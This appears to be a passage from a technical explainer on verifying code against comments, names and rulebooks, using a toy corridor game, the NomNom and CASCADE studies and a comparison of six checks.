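On 344 functions that process lists, 24 percent of the names from a language model alone were accurate. Adding the recorded inputs and outputs raised this to 60 percent, and testing the names raised it to 82 percent, but the tool then gave a name for only 42 percent of functions. With repeated attempts and some reordering, it named 76 percent of functions with 79 percent accuracy. In one run, the test approved 116 of 198 accurate names and 25 of 146 inaccurate ones, so approval multiplied the odds that a name was accurate by

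(116 / 198) / (25 / 146) ≈ 3.4.

The researchers counted a name as accurate only if its spelling was close enough to a name a person had chosen, so they rejected some good synonyms.

They also ran two studies with 18 students each. In one, students explained what the functions in four programs did and how they worked together. Two programs had unvalidated names from the language model, and two had validated names from NomNom. Average comprehension scores were 18 percent with the unvalidated names and 76 percent with the validated ones. None of the 12 unvalidated names was appropriate, and eight were misleading. Some students noticed that a name didn't fit but trusted it anyway. In the other study, students rated 76 percent of NomNom's names as appropriate, compared with 2 percent of the unvalidated ones. Neither study included neutral names, so bad names could have lowered comprehension as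 much as good names raised it.

This method would miss the error in the corridor program. Suppose the rule about the key were in a helper function called `spend_key` that wrongly returned its input unchanged. Given only the name, a second model would probably write a function that returns false. If no recorded game went through the door, both versions would pass, and the tool would approve the name. If a recorded game did go through the door, the program would already have failed its acceptance test. Comparing the two helpers directly on the input "true" would catch the error, because one would return true and the other false.

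NomNom tests only function names. Nazari and colleagues left testing comments for future work, and CASCADE now does something similar for documentation.

### A test state for each rule

The checks so far start from the program's own text. A developer can instead go through the rulebook, build a state in which each sentence must take effect, and write down the required result. For the corridor, this gives:

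| Rule | State and action | Required result | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is locked | cell 3, no key, "right" | stays in cell 3 | passes |
| Entering cell 4 uses up a key | cell 3, with key, "right" | cell 4, no key | fails: the key remains |
| The door locks again behind the player | cell 5, no key, "left" | stays in cell 5 | passes |
| Collecting both coins wins | cell 4, no key, only the coin in cell 5 left, "right" | no coins left, game over | passes |

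The one failure shows which rule is broken. This method compares the program with the rulebook and ignores the comments, so it finds masked errors, shared errors and three-way splits but can't find text errors.

A test that starts from a chosen position does not depend on random play to reach a rare situation. In the chess variant that Aguilar Martín studied, a single test position at the move limit with unequal armies would always reach the tiebreak, but only a developer who knew about that rule would write one. The checks that exposed the fault in Beacon use the true game instead of a rulebook.

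Testing rules one at a time can miss errors in how they interact. Four rules form six pairs and twenty form 190, so a developer will usually have to choose which combinations to test. Some states constructed for a test may also be impossible in real play. For instance, no player can be in cell 5 with a key, so a failure in that state would not affect the planner.

### The six checks on the corridor program

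| Check | Would it expose the missing line? | Errors it misses even when it works well |
|---|---|---|
| Review without names | Yes, if the reviewer follows the key's value | Shared errors |
| Compare descriptions | Perhaps; more likely if the model lists when each field changes | Shared errors |
| Assertion from the comment | Yes, as soon as a test enters cell 4 with the key | Shared errors |
| Inconsistency detector | Probably, if it reads the comment | Shared errors |
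| Name validation | No, unless it compares the two helper functions directly | Shared errors and anything in the comments |
| Test state for each rule | Yes | Text errors and rules missing from the rulebook |

Using assertions from the comments together with tests from the rulebook helps show whether the code, the comment or both are wrong. If the program passes the assertion but fails the rule test, the code and the comment share an error. If it fails the assertion but passes the rule test, only the comment is wrong. If it fails both, comparing the comment with the rulebook shows whether the error is masked (the comment is right) or there is a three-way split (the comment is also wrong, but differs from the code).

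Running the tools takes less time than interpreting their warnings. DocPrism took about 22 seconds per function, while a person needed 5 to 15 minutes to judge each function it flagged. At that speed, DocPrism would take about an hour to check five functions after each of 33 revisions, or about two minutes to check only the final version.

### When the check repeats the mistake

A check is much weaker if it depends on the same misreading as the program. Suppose a language model wrongly believes that the player keeps the key. It may write that belief into the comment and the code, and later into the assertion and the expected result of the rule test, so that every check passes. A person could instead write the expected results, or take them from a record of the player going through the door. Asking a person only to approve the model's assertions is less reliable, since the programmers in Kaufman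 and colleagues' experiment accepted about half of the wrong ones.

Ambiguous text can cause the opposite problem, a false alarm. Endres and colleagues describe a function meant to remove every number that appears more than once, so 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 3, 4. Its docstring could also mean that one copy of each number should stay. A model that read it this way might write both a test and a new implementation that keep one 2. The correct function would fail the test and the new one would pass, so a detector like CASCADE could report an error that doesn't exist. Two pieces of code written by the same model are therefore not independent evidence of what a docstring means.

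Tests can also miss wrong labels if the program uses them consistently. In the version of the corridor that calls the key a life, an assertion based on the comment about the enemy would check that `lives` falls by one in cell 4, and it would pass. Someone would have to compare the labels with a rulebook to find the mistake.
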